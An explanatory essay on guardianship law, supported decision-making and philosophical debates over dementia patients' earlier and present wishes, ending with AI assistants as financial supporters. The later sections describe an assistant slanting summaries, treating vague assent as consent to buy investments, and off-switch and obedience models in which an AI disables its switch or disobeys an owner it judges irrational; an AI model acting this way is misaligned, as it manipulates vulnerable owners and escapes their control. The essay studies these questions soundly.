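A judge can also grant a limited guardianship, which gives the guardian only some of the powers available under state law. A woman who can manage her shopping but not her investments could lose control of only the investments. Kohn and English (2022), in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships*, trace the first such statute to Idaho in 1976. Over forty states had one by 1987. Yet the best evidence they could find suggests that the vast majority of guardianships are still full.

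Kohn and English conclude that a law must do more than state a preference for limited guardianship orders. Since 1997, the uniform acts have required anyone who requests a full guardianship to explain why a limited one would be inappropriate. The 2017 act adds a model petition and a model order, which the National Center on Elder Abuse expects to make limited orders easier to request and write. English chaired the drafting committee and Kohn was its reporter, so they are arguing for a statute they helped draft. They do not test whether judges who use the new forms grant fewer full guardianships.

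Families of people with dementia also have a reason to request all guardianship powers at once. A daughter who obtains power over her parent's investments this year may need power over the bank account next year, and each request can require another hearing and more legal fees.

Article 5 of the 2017 act allows a judge to make a single order without appointing anyone (summarized in Montana Courts, 2017). The Kansas Judicial Council gives the sale of a house as an example. A judge could presumably use the same power to end one standing instruction, such as a payment to a fraudulent charity, and leave the owner in charge of the rest.

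Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the Court of Protection should preferably make a single decision itself rather than appoint a deputy. If it appoints one, the deputy's powers should be as limited in scope and duration as is reasonably practicable, and the deputy may not make a decision that he has reason to think the person can make herself. Even so, the court commonly gives a deputy for someone with advanced dementia general authority over her property, because bills and benefits need attention every week. The Public Guardian supervises deputies through reports and visits, and the court can require a security bond against losses.

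### R.'s case and the right to a lawyer

A person who wants to leave a guardianship usually has to return to court. R., a man in Maine with moderate vascular dementia, did so in December 2024, after more than two years with the state's Department of Health and Human Services as his guardian. He could say what he wanted, but he did not believe he had ever had a stroke, though he had had several. He had given money to a woman he had never met, believing that she was his girlfriend and had inherited $35 million. He wanted to drive to Michigan to find her, but he had no car or licence. R. himself was about to inherit a substantial sum.

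The probate court refused to end the guardianship and made the department his conservator as well. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court upheld both decisions in *Adult Guardianship and Conservatorship of R* (2026). It also held for the first time that people in these proceedings have a right to effective counsel at every stage. A person who claims their counsel was ineffective must show that the lawyer's work was objectively unreasonable and affected the outcome.

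R.'s lawyer had not obtained an independent psychological evaluation, and she did not seem to realise until midway through the second day of the hearing that nobody had done one. R. still lost, because nothing in the record suggested that an evaluation would have helped him. This is difficult for people like R. to show, since the best evidence of what an evaluation would have found is the evaluation itself. They can, however, bring new evidence to the trial court for up to a year after the deadline to appeal.

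The right depends on having a lawyer. The 2017 uniform act lets states choose whether to provide a lawyer to everyone facing guardianship or only to those who request one, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings* (2017). The lawyer's job is to argue for what the client wants, even if the lawyer thinks it unwise. The coalition notes elsewhere that Maine does not appear to provide a lawyer in emergency guardianship cases.

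Even a successful challenge can take years. Cindy Thielen, a disabled woman without dementia, was attending university in 2015 when she asked a Maine court to end her guardianship. The Maine Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime* reports that the guardianship ended in 2022.

### Theft, fees and weak monitoring

In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 20 closed cases of abuse by guardians. The guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, and in 12 of the cases the courts had failed to oversee them after appointment. The office's investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under two invented identities, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements in all four. Because the office chose cases in which something had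 gone wrong, its figures do not show how often guardians steal.

National counts can also be incomplete. *Cognitive dissonance* (2026), a column by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, cites a government figure of 111 confirmed cases of misappropriation by guardians over ten years, with losses of ¥860 million. Japanese courts have reported several hundred cases in single years, so the true total is probably higher, or the figure covers only some guardians.

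A guardian can also do harm without stealing. The same column describes a woman with a brain injury whose two guardians let her have ¥25,000 every ten days and another ¥13,000 a week. She said she could afford only one meal a day. Her guardians collected more than ¥1 million a year from her in fees, and she was not allowed to check her own assets. This March, thirteen years after the court appointed the guardians, a doctor found that she could live independently. An annual account could list all these payments correctly without showing the court whether she was going hungry.

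McCall, Fraidenburgh and colleagues (2026), who are practising lawyers, report in *Private Wealth 2026* that self-interested people in California are making more attempts to become conservators, who can sell a client's assets and earn a commission on the sale. They give no numbers. They advise clients to name their preferred conservator in advance.

Unlike a guardianship, a restraining order against someone else can protect an older person without restricting that person's own rights. In one case, an 86-year-old man whose doctors had declared him incapacitated signed an agreement to pay a lawyer a $100,000 retainer. His daughter obtained a restraining order against the lawyer, and the appeal court upheld it without deciding whether the man had capacity.

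### Article 12 and the case against substitute decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for example to own a house and to sell it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, argues in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away legal capacity. The committee's interpretations carry weight, but they do not bind states as the treaty does.

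On this view, the English test of capacity is discriminatory because someone else may make the decision for a person who fails it. The committee objects that states apply such tests unequally to disabled people, and that an assessor cannot reliably judge the inner workings of another person's mind. It wants states to provide support without a capacity test and to abolish substitute decision-making. It says that states do not comply with the convention if they keep guardianship alongside a new system of support.

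The committee's definition of substitute decision-making has widened since 2014, when it listed three features joined by "and": a person loses legal capacity, even for a single decision; others can appoint a decision-maker against the person's will; and the decision-maker follows the person's objective best interests. The *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or", so any one feature is now enough. The definition covers limited guardianships and arguably English lasting powers of attorney, because an attorney must act in the best interests of the person who granted the power.

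Several governments never accepted this reading. When Canada ratified the convention, it reserved the right to keep substitute decisions in appropriate circumstances and with safeguards, and Australia declared that the convention allows them as a last resort. The committee has kept to its reading, and in 2023 it told Germany that its new guardianship law still allowed substitute decisions, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance. It criticized Finland on similar grounds in 2025, according to a later compilation (International Disability Alliance, 2025). Peru and Colombia have abolished most adult guardianship, but their courts can still appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express their will at all.

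The psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that a complete ban on substitute decision-making could harm people's health, and sometimes lead to their deaths, when they are too ill to decide. Where money is concerned, severe dementia is perhaps the clearest example. A woman who no longer speaks or recognises her daughter cannot renew the contract with her care agency, however patiently somebody explains it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that if significant efforts fail to establish what she wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Critics reply that somebody else is still deciding, which seems right, though the rule does change what that person should look for.

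The two sides disagree more sharply about R.'s case because his wishes are clear. He wants to send money to a woman who is probably deceiving him. The committee calls for protection against undue influence, but it also insists on the right to take risks and make mistakes. Read strictly, its position would allow the state to pursue the woman and give R. all the help he would accept, but not to appoint a conservator to control his inheritance. Maine's courts were unwilling to leave him with so little protection, and most families would be too.

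### "Best interests" against "will and preferences"

The disagreement can affect an ordinary payment, such as the nephew's £200 a month, when the owner's care bills exceed her income. An English deputy decides in her best interests, taking into account her past and present wishes, her values and the views of those who care for her. The deputy can conclude that she needs the money more than the nephew does. Someone following her will and preferences asks whether she would still send it, and she may well have done so if she always put family before comfort.

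The 2017 uniform act combines the two standards. A guardian should make the decision he reasonably believes the person would make, unless it would unreasonably harm her. If he cannot tell what she would choose, he turns to her best interest. English law has moved in a similar direction. In *Aintree v James* (2013), a medical treatment case, the UK Supreme Court said that the purpose of the best-interests test was to consider matters from the patient's point of view. Neither the act nor the ruling settles what to do when a person's earlier wishes conflict with her present ones, a question philosophers have debated for decades.

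### Agreements in Texas, tiers in Ireland

In 2015, Texas became the first American state to pass a law on supported decision-making agreements. An adult with a disability, which can include dementia, can sign one with a supporter before a notary or two witnesses. The supporter may help her obtain information, understand her options and tell others what she has decided, but may not decide for her. Supporters must act loyally and avoid conflicts of interest, and either party can end the agreement at any time. A bank that relies on the agreement in good faith is protected from liability, and anyone who sees the agreement and suspects the supporter of exploitation must report this to the state.

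A supported decision-making agreement in Texas is cheap and quick to make, but it doesn't let the supporter stop a bad payment. A woman with early dementia could use one to have her son explain a new pension fund. If she later stops understanding his explanations, the agreement doesn't provide for a next step.

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, most of which took effect in April 2023, provides more stages.

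| Arrangement | Who makes the decision | How it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making assistance | The person, with a helper she has chosen | Written agreement |
| Co-decision-making | The person and someone she trusts, jointly | Registered agreement |
| Decision-making representation | A representative, within limits set by the court | Court order |

In the middle tier, a woman and her brother might decide together about her savings. He must go along with her wishes unless that would foreseeably cause serious harm. She keeps a real say for longer than she would under a guardianship, and a salesman needs her brother's signature as well as hers. The Act uses the term "will and preferences" where English law uses "best interests", but it does not meet the UN committee's demands either, because it keeps a test of mental capacity and allows a court to appoint a representative.

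### Japan's law of 2026 and other recent changes

Japan is about to make a larger change. At present, a family court puts each person into one of three tiers according to ability, which the Courts of Japan's *Adult Guardianship System* calls assistance, curatorship and guardianship. A July 2026 reform briefing from Japan's Ministry of Justice, *成年後見制度に関する制度改正の状況について*, reports that guardianship, the most restrictive tier, covered 180,828 people at the end of 2025, against 58,162 under curatorship and 18,078 under assistance. About 70% of these people were therefore under guardianship, which fits the American finding that making less restrictive orders available is rarely enough to get courts to use them.

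Japan's parliament passed the new law on 17 June, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*, and it must take effect by late December 2028. It abolishes the upper two tiers of guardianship. Instead, a court will give a helper power over particular matters, such as dividing an inheritance, if the person consents and needs the help. The court can end the arrangement when she no longer needs it, even if she has not recovered. Under the present rules, guardianship lasts until her abilities return, which in most dementias means until she dies. The helper will have to find out what she wants, and the court will be able to replace a helper who, for instance, never meets her.

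One broader power remains for people who constantly lack the ability to understand their affairs. After hearing from at least two doctors, a court may let a special helper cancel their important property transactions. In a resolution citing Article 12, a committee of the upper house asked the government to use this power only where truly necessary. The committee also asked for stronger consumer protection, because guardians will lose their general power to cancel purchases and more people could fall victim to dishonest sellers.

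According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, a court will be able to appoint a representative solely to receive a legal notice for someone who constantly lacks understanding and has nobody else to receive it. If a care agency wrote to such a person to cancel its contract, a representative might have to receive the letter, even if the person's AI assistant had already opened, summarised and filed it.

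The Council of the EU has adopted a regulation that will make a guardian's authority easier to prove abroad. Member states will recognise one another's protective measures, with limited exceptions. Representatives will be able to carry an EU certificate, as described in The Brussels Times' *New EU rules promise stronger cross-border protection for vulnerable adults*. Most of the rules apply 30 months after the regulation enters into force. An AI assistant could check a standard certificate more easily than a court order in a foreign language.

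Some reforms widen what others may decide. Since 1 September 2026, the standard functions of guardians in New South Wales have included consent to restrictive practices, such as locked doors or a lap belt on a wheelchair, according to Legal 500's *Guardianship Regulation 2026 (NSW)* (2026). The publication suggests that people appointing their own guardian in advance consider whether to leave that power out.

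### Evaluations of supported decision-making

The evidence that supported decision-making works is limited, and little of it concerns dementia. In Massachusetts, the Human Services Research Institute evaluated a pilot that began in 2014 with nine adults, most of whom had intellectual or developmental disabilities. The participants chose their own supporters, signed agreements and gave interviews over two years. Many reported more confidence, and the evaluators found no abuse or financial exploitation. The pilot cannot show how often exploitation would occur among thousands of people, because it had only nine volunteers, their supporters were carefully chosen, and there was no comparison group.

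In 2017, Christine Bigby and colleagues reviewed six Australian pilots of supported decision-making, which also produced promising reports but measured outcomes poorly. The organisers had particular trouble finding supporters for people without close family or friends, who are also the most likely to depend on an AI assistant.

Craig Sinclair and colleagues interviewed 25 people with dementia and 32 family members in Australia in 2019, asking how the families made decisions and what they thought of supported decision-making. Families described trying to keep the person with dementia involved as their abilities changed. The study did not test whether formal support helped anyone keep control or protect their money.

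Findings about adults with intellectual disabilities apply only partly to people with dementia. An adult with a stable intellectual disability may become better at making decisions with practice, and the UN committee hopes that support will build such skills. Someone with Alzheimer's disease will usually need more help each year, and may forget what was explained, what was agreed and eventually who the supporter is. In 2013, Nina Kohn and two colleagues warned that researchers knew very little about what happens between supporters and the people they help, and that a supporter could manipulate someone while appearing to assist her.

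### Could an AI assistant be a supporter?

An AI assistant probably cannot be a supporter under the uniform act. A Hawaii House bill to adopt that act defines supported decision-making as "assistance from one or more persons". Ireland requires a co-decision-maker to be a relative or friend with whom the person has built up trust, which rules out both an AI assistant and the company that sells it.

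An AI assistant may still affect whether a court appoints a guardian. A bill for the same act in the Colorado General Assembly lists "appropriate technological assistance" among the less restrictive alternatives to guardianship. Before appointing a guardian, judges in Maine must ask whether the person could manage with technology. Under such a rule, a woman who relies on her assistant to explain her bank statement could keep control of her account if her lawyer can show the judge that she understands the explanations.

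An AI assistant could do much of what a supporter does under Texas's supported decision-making law. If a care agency raises its price, the assistant can explain the letter in plain words, compare the new price with the last six bills, and later remind the person what she decided. It can do this at any hour and as often as she needs. It can also keep a record of each question and answer, which few families do. For someone who lives alone, the realistic alternative may be no support at all.

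But the assistant's choice of words can also push its owner towards an answer. "Your carers need a little more to keep visiting" and "the agency wants 20% more" could both summarise the same letter from a care agency. A son can slant an explanation too, but his sister might overhear and challenge him. An owner who relies on the assistant for her information may have no other version to compare, and the assistant's record may contain only the version it gave her. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says outsiders need a way to challenge a supporter who departs from the person's will. They could do that here only if they could see the original letter as well as the summary.

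An AI assistant can also carry out the decisions it explains. A supporter under Texas law who describes an investment must leave the choice to the account owner, who places the order herself. An assistant with access to her account can recommend the investment, take a vague "that sounds fine" as consent and buy it within a minute, without anyone else checking whether she understood.

The company that provides an AI agent may have a financial interest in what the person decides. If it earned a commission on purchases, or lost a subscription whenever an owner cancelled, it would have the kind of conflict of interest that Texas tells human supporters to avoid. Price is another obstacle, because the UN committee wants support to be available at nominal or no cost, and the plans that include OpenAI's always-on assistants start at $100 a month.

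The committee also says that a person must be able to refuse support or end it at any time. This is easy to honour when an AI assistant only explains things, because a person who switches it off loses only the explanations and their finances are unaffected. If the assistant also pays their care agency, switching it off could end the care visits too. A human supporter could keep the visits going, for instance by moving the payments to an ordinary bank standing order before the person switches the assistant off.

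## Philosophical arguments about earlier and present wishes

Anyone who decides for a person with dementia may find that her wishes at 80 differ from those she had at 70. Philosophers have debated since the 1980s which wishes should count, mostly in decisions about medical treatment, and they keep returning to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who got to know her noticed that she read her mystery novel in no apparent order and couldn't seem to remember names, yet he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever met.

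In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's. He imagined that, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the disease. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) recounts his question of whether others should now follow her instructions. Dworkin concluded that following them would respect her autonomy and would also be better for her, even though she was enjoying her life.

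### Dworkin on the earlier decision

Dworkin had worked out the argument about autonomy some years before. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person making it. A common answer is that people usually know their own interests best. He rejects it, because autonomy also covers people who act against what they themselves think is good for them, such as a smoker who wishes he would stop. He thinks its purpose is to let people shape their lives by their own values, and from there he argues as follows:

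1. The right to autonomy protects a person's general capacity to run her life by her own values.
2. Serious dementia destroys that capacity, so her present wishes no longer carry the right.
3. While she still had the capacity, she decided how others should treat her if she became demented, and she never changed her mind while she could.
4. Therefore, respecting her autonomy means following that decision, even against what she wants now.

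Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He supports it with the story of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later asks for one. When he needs blood, he pleads for it. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him if he is lucid, though they are sure he will be appalled the next day, but should refuse if an accident has left him temporarily deranged. The man will regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin infers that capacity is the relevant difference, and that the man can cancel his earlier decision only when he is lucid.

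The story is persuasive for a man who will recover, but Margo will not, so she will never be appalled at what her doctors did. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the opposite view, that respect for autonomy covers only the desires a person can still be said to have. Dworkin admits that his conclusion is austere, since it can mean letting patients die when they are begging to live. He allows that people may have good reasons to give in to such pleas, but says that doing so would violate the patient's autonomy.

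Dworkin's argument also covers fewer people than it first seems to. It requires that the person actually made a decision with her present circumstances in mind. Evidence that a choice would suit her character is not enough, which would presumably rule out a machine's prediction of her preferences as well. He says the great majority of people with dementia have made no such decision. Someone with mild dementia, whose choices are fairly stable and in character, keeps the right to decide for herself now. For Dworkin, this right depends on the capacity to direct a whole life, whereas the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* tests capacity for each decision separately. A person who becomes lucid now and then, with contradictory wishes each time, lacks the capacity he describes even when she is lucid.

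Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* adds an argument about what is good for the person. It distinguishes her experiential interests, which are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from her critical interests, which concern the things she believes make her life a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates this with a sailor who loves his wooden boat. On Dworkin's view, it makes sense to preserve the boat for the sailor's sake even after he dies, so it hardly matters if he no longer enjoys it. Someone with serious dementia cannot form a new view of her life as a whole, so her old critical interests remain her most important ones.

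Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, objects to ranking someone's ideals above avoiding pain, because a tiny gain for those ideals is not worth intense and prolonged pain.

### Dresser on the present patient

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks the law has been protecting the wrong interests. Her argument in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986) runs roughly like this:

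1. A person has an interest only in what her present capacities let her feel or care about.
2. Someone with severe dementia may no longer care about her former values, so following them does nothing for her and may hurt her.
3. Whoever decides for her should do what is best for her.
4. Therefore, her present interests should prevail when the two conflict.

Dresser is most convincing on how courts have used former wishes. In the Massachusetts case *In re Spring*, a conscious but senile 78-year-old man needed dialysis and might have lived five more years with it. The court let the treatment stop because his wife and son believed he would have wanted that, although it cited no clear evidence of what he had wanted while competent. According to press reports, he had told his nurses that he wanted to live. Dresser suspects that when people appeal to a patient's former wishes, the interests of relatives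 and taxpayers often influence the decision without anyone having to defend those interests.

The first premise is harder to accept. Franklin-Hall gives the example of a scholar whose last book is destroyed in manuscript after dementia has made him forget it. Many people would say that he had been wronged and was also worse off, a judgment that conflicts with Dresser's premise. Her practical conclusions, however, are milder than the premise suggests. Dresser's *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) argues that others should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser 2018) bases similar limits partly on duties towards people with disabilities.

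Dresser also makes a more radical argument, drawn from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that identity over time comes in degrees and depends on links of memory, belief, intention and desire. If dementia leaves few of these links, the woman who signed the directive may be a different person from the patient and have no more right to decide for the patient than a stranger. Dworkin concedes that many of his arguments would fail if this were true.

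But people with moderate dementia often keep much of their memory and personality, so the argument would apply to few of them. Also, if the earlier woman no longer exists, it is unclear why her savings belong to the patient and not to her heirs. Jeff McMahan avoids this problem by treating the earlier woman and the patient as the same person, while holding that they have less reason to care about each other as the psychological ties between them weaken.

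### Jaworska on people who still value things

Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) she disputes his claims that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy.

1. A person's wishes have authority when they express what she values, and she can value things without having a view of her life as a whole.
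2. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things, such as family ties or helping others.
3. What stops them acting on these values is mostly confusion and poor memory, and other people can make up for that.
4. Therefore, their present values should guide their treatment, as they would for anyone whose values had changed.

A person who values something, and doesn't merely want it, thinks it is good, can usually give some reason why, and believes she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring about it. Jaworska discusses someone with dementia who badly wants a new truck. He still values his grandchildren's financial security but does not see that buying the truck would endanger it, so stopping the purchase would serve his own present values.

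The third premise is the best part of the argument, because a woman who can't work out how to visit her sister may still know that her sister matters to her. It is much harder to tell a value from a passing urge. "I want to go out" could express either, and someone whose speech is failing may be unable to give the reason that would show which it is. Jaworska later lowered the threshold to caring, a steady emotional attachment that requires no judgement about what is good. This brings her closer to the UN committee's reading of Article 12, though the committee would reject any threshold. The lower threshold also lets a fairly simple present attachment override everything the person used to live for.

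### Franklin-Hall on values lost to illness

Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about when present wishes lose their authority, but each then gives all of it to either the earlier or the present outlook. Franklin-Hall argues that others should consider the person's values one at a time:

1. Others normally follow a person's current values because she has revised her old ones.
2. She can revise a value only while she can still understand and appreciate why she held it.
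3. Dementia may take away her grasp of one value and leave others intact.
4. Therefore, a value she lost in this way still counts towards her good, alongside what she cares about now.

He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who wrote of such a patient that "the disease changed her mind". One of his examples is Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and enjoys giving family heirlooms to neighbours. Her daughter knows that she used to want to keep them in the family. On Jaworska's later view, only the joy counts at 85, because Ms Bell still cares about pleasing people. If by 88 she cares about nothing at all, her earlier wish counts again. Her daughter would have to let her give the heirlooms away at 85, knowing that her mother would have an interest in keeping them in the family three years later. That seems wrong, and Franklin-Hall's view avoids it by counting both her joy and her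 earlier wish throughout.

It then has to deal with conflicts between them. He suggests imagining Ms Bell just before her illness, watching her present life with sympathy and knowing that she is about to live it. He says others should do what she would want at that point. He accepts that this may seem to favour the past, but says that only the unimpaired woman can consider both sides.

In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020), Emily Walsh argues that living with dementia is a transformative experience and that the new preferences it produces are legitimate. Franklin-Hall agrees that the patient may have learned something her earlier self could not know, but he thinks people can sometimes tell what caused a change. For example, a grandmother who no longer recognises her grandchildren has not concluded that they are unimportant. In less obvious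 cases, he says, someone would have to talk to the patient about what she used to value, because a diagnosis alone shows very little.

### Ulysses contracts

In the Greek story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him when the Sirens' song makes him beg for release. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements. A man with bipolar disorder might authorise hospital treatment for his next manic episode and tell his doctors to disregard his objections during it. *Steering clear of Akrasia* (2023), a review of these "Ulysses contracts", describes them as directives in which patients give up the ability to object later if they lose capacity.

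Franklin-Hall (2023) argues in *Binding the Self* that an earlier instruction should override a later refusal only if it better expresses the values the person still holds. A manic patient's earlier instruction could meet this test, because he may still care about his job and marriage as much as ever despite the mania. Someone who has calmly reconsidered is free to refuse, even if he solemnly promised not to.

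In an example of Parfit's that Dresser retells, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever loses his ideals and asks. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe, years later, that her husband cannot release her from the promise. Under Franklin-Hall's test, he probably could, because he still understands socialism and has given it up. If dementia had destroyed his understanding of it, the promise might still bind her.

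One objection to these contracts is that being able to abandon a commitment is part of running one's own life. Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, argues that a person's earlier and later selves can be separate units of moral concern even when they are physically and psychologically continuous. If so, binding the later self raises a question of fairness between two parties. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some right to decide in the present because of the "sense of liberty" it provides, and a binding instruction would take that away each time it overrode a refusal.

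*Ulysses revisited* (2024) defines Ulysses contracts as covering a temporary loss of competence. After an episode of mania, the patient can say whether the contract helped and rewrite it. Someone with a progressive dementia will probably never get that chance, so a badly drafted instruction stays in force. Under the contract, others must also ignore the person's protests, which may be the only sign that somebody is misusing it.

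### Saving for the grandchildren or spending now

Most of these arguments concern dying, where the decision is all or nothing. Money can be divided, and someone who spends too much this week can often spend less next week. But decisions about money also attract people who stand to gain from a particular answer. Courts faced this problem as early as the nineteenth century, when, according to Dresser, they adopted substituted judgement (asking what an incompetent person would have chosen) to decide when to make awards from such people's estates.

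Suppose a widow of 72 told her daughter and her AI assistant to save everything for her grandchildren. She is now 80 and has moderate dementia. Her pension covers her care and bills, and she has £60,000 in savings. She wants a taxi to a café most days, cake for whoever comes with her, and flowers for her room, which would cost £90 a week in total. Over five years that would come to £23,400 and leave £36,600 for the grandchildren, before interest.

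Dresser's argument implies that she should have the café and the flowers. The one good reason to spend less on them would be to save for care she may need later, such as a night carer at 84. The grandchildren's hopes might deserve some weight too, but anyone who counted them would have to admit that these were the grandchildren's interests and not hers.

Dworkin would first ask whether she can still direct her own life. If she asks for the café every day and was always sociable, he would probably let her decide, even if her choice is imprudent. If her wishes contradict one another from day to day, she has no right to have them followed for the sake of autonomy. Autonomy doesn't require following her old instruction either, because she was not thinking about dementia when she gave it. The decision then depends on what is good for her. Her grandchildren's prospects are the kind of thing he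 counts as a critical interest, so he would lean towards saving.

Dworkin's answer would be much firmer if she had written that the money must go to the grandchildren even if she developed dementia and asked for treats. One of his examples is a person who directs that his property go to charity instead of paying for his care. Even then, Dworkin accepts that refusing what someone now wants may upset her so badly that it does more harm than good.

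For Jaworska, what the daughter should do depends largely on what the widow says about the café. If the widow says that her friend Joan has been good to her and that she likes to treat Joan, she is expressing a value, and the daughter should help her act on it. If she is also delighted when the grandchildren visit and wants them to have a good start, she holds both values now. Her daughter would then have to help her reconcile them, since the widow may not be able to see that spending money on taxis leaves less for the grandchildren.

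Franklin-Hall would ask whether she still understands why she was saving. If she says that her grandchildren have good jobs and she would rather spend the money at the café, she has changed her mind as anyone might. If she no longer knows that she has grandchildren, she has not revised her wish to provide for them, and that wish still counts alongside the pleasure she gets from the café. Her 72-year-old self, seeing how much the outings cheer her up, might well agree to £90 a week and ask her daughter to protect the rest. But she might also have been someone who never took a taxi and would be horrified.

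### When the instruction did not foresee the illness

"Save everything" could have meant that the mother wanted to live as frugally as possible, only that nobody should talk her into a cruise, or that she wanted to save whatever was left after a comfortable old age. The daughter can look for clues in how her mother lived, but an assistant that applies the words literally will refuse the taxi whichever she meant.

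The widow may also have been wrong about the future, and Franklin-Hall would discount a value judgement that rested on a mistaken prediction. If the widow assumed that dementia would leave her unable to enjoy anything, she had no reason to set money aside for enjoyment, and her instruction deserves less weight now that she does enjoy things. She may also not have thought about care costs. A care home charging £1,200 a week could take most of the £60,000 within a year, in which case most of the money saved by refusing her the café would have gone to the home rather than to her grandchildren.

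The President's Council on Bioethics, a former advisory body to the US president, concluded that no legal instrument can replace wise and loving choices made on the spot. That is sensible advice for a family whose members are present and have nothing to gain, but here the choice is made by the grandchildren's mother, or by an assistant that nobody has told about the dementia. None of the four philosophers says how much weight to give a value the person has lost against a present pleasure, so a daughter who allowed £90 a week and one who allowed £20 could both claim to be following Franklin-Hall.

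## Decision models of when to obey a person who may be impaired

An assistant that has to choose between a widow's old wishes and her new ones needs a rough measure of how much each counts, which a philosophical argument can leave out. Since 2016, computer scientists have built small mathematical models of when a machine should follow a person's instructions, ask first, or act on its own judgement. None of the main models is about dementia, but several involve a person who sometimes chooses badly, and they help show what the machine's choice should depend on.

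### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, wanted to know when a machine would let a person turn it off. Their game has two moves:

1. The assistant acts at once, switches itself off, or tells its owner what it plans to do and waits.
2. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Switching off has a value of zero to both of them. The action has some value to the owner, possibly negative, which she knows and the assistant doesn't. The assistant's only aim is to do what is good for her.

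Suppose an assistant finds a new insurance policy. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the policy would be worth £100 to the assistant's owner and a 30% chance that it would cost her £200, perhaps because it leaves out something she needs. Buying the policy without asking is worth £10 on average (£70 minus £60). Asking is worth £70 on average if she is rational, because she will accept a good policy and refuse a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational owner is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is better whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out well or badly, because her answer gives it information about what she wants.

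The advantage of asking shrinks if she makes mistakes. Asking is worth £44 if she chooses correctly 80% of the time, but only £5 if she chooses at random, which is less than the £10 from buying the policy without asking. The two options are worth the same when she is right about 54% of the time. If the assistant is already 95% sure that the policy is good, she has to be right more than 90% of the time for asking to be the better option. An assistant that is certain what she wants has nothing to learn from her, so it will defer only if she never makes a mistake.

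The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. An off switch would be irresponsible because the car's task is clear and the toddler could not tell a dangerous fault from a boring journey. The paper points out that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes by assuming a "noisily rational" person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The chance that she allows an action worth U to her is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is £100, she would wrongly allow a £20 loss 45% of the time, a £200 loss 12% of the time, and a £1,000 loss about once in 22,000 times.

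That does not describe many people with dementia well. R., the man in Maine who gave money to a supposed girlfriend he had never met, was wrong when the stakes were very high. Fraudsters also work hardest on the biggest payments, so the owner's mistakes may become more likely as the stakes rise. In the model, the assistant should never defer to an owner who becomes more likely, on average, to approve an action as it gets worse for her.

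*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption about small stakes. Its version, which the insurance example follows, needs only five quantities: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the owner's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Separating the last two is useful because someone who approves every request is always right about good policies and always wrong about bad ones. Asking her about the insurance is worth £70 minus £60, the same as not asking, so a confirmation screen doesn't protect her.

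In this model, an assistant that believes its owner is too irrational to judge what is good for her has no incentive to let her decide, even though its purpose is to benefit her. She has a say only as long as her choices are useful evidence, because the model does not include a right to choose.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the assistant permanently unsure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Some doubt is still needed. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences, and the assistant uses them to estimate what she wants. If she is not fully rational, the assistant will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about its estimate, although uncertainty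 alone does not guarantee this.

Both papers leave repeated decisions to future work. In the original game, the assistant's only source of information is also the owner's answer. An assistant with six years of her emails and bank statements has many other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine in that position might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

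### Learning from a series of orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a machine that always obeys with one that infers what a person values from her successive orders. The second machine can follow an order or act on its estimate of what she really wants.

The machine that infers the person's values does at least as well on average as the obedient one if its model of her is accurate. It does better if she is also not perfectly rational, but only by sometimes disobeying her. In simulations with ten possible actions in each round, it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When she was more erratic, it eventually gained more by using its own judgement, but this took longer because erratic orders are weaker evidence of what someone wants.

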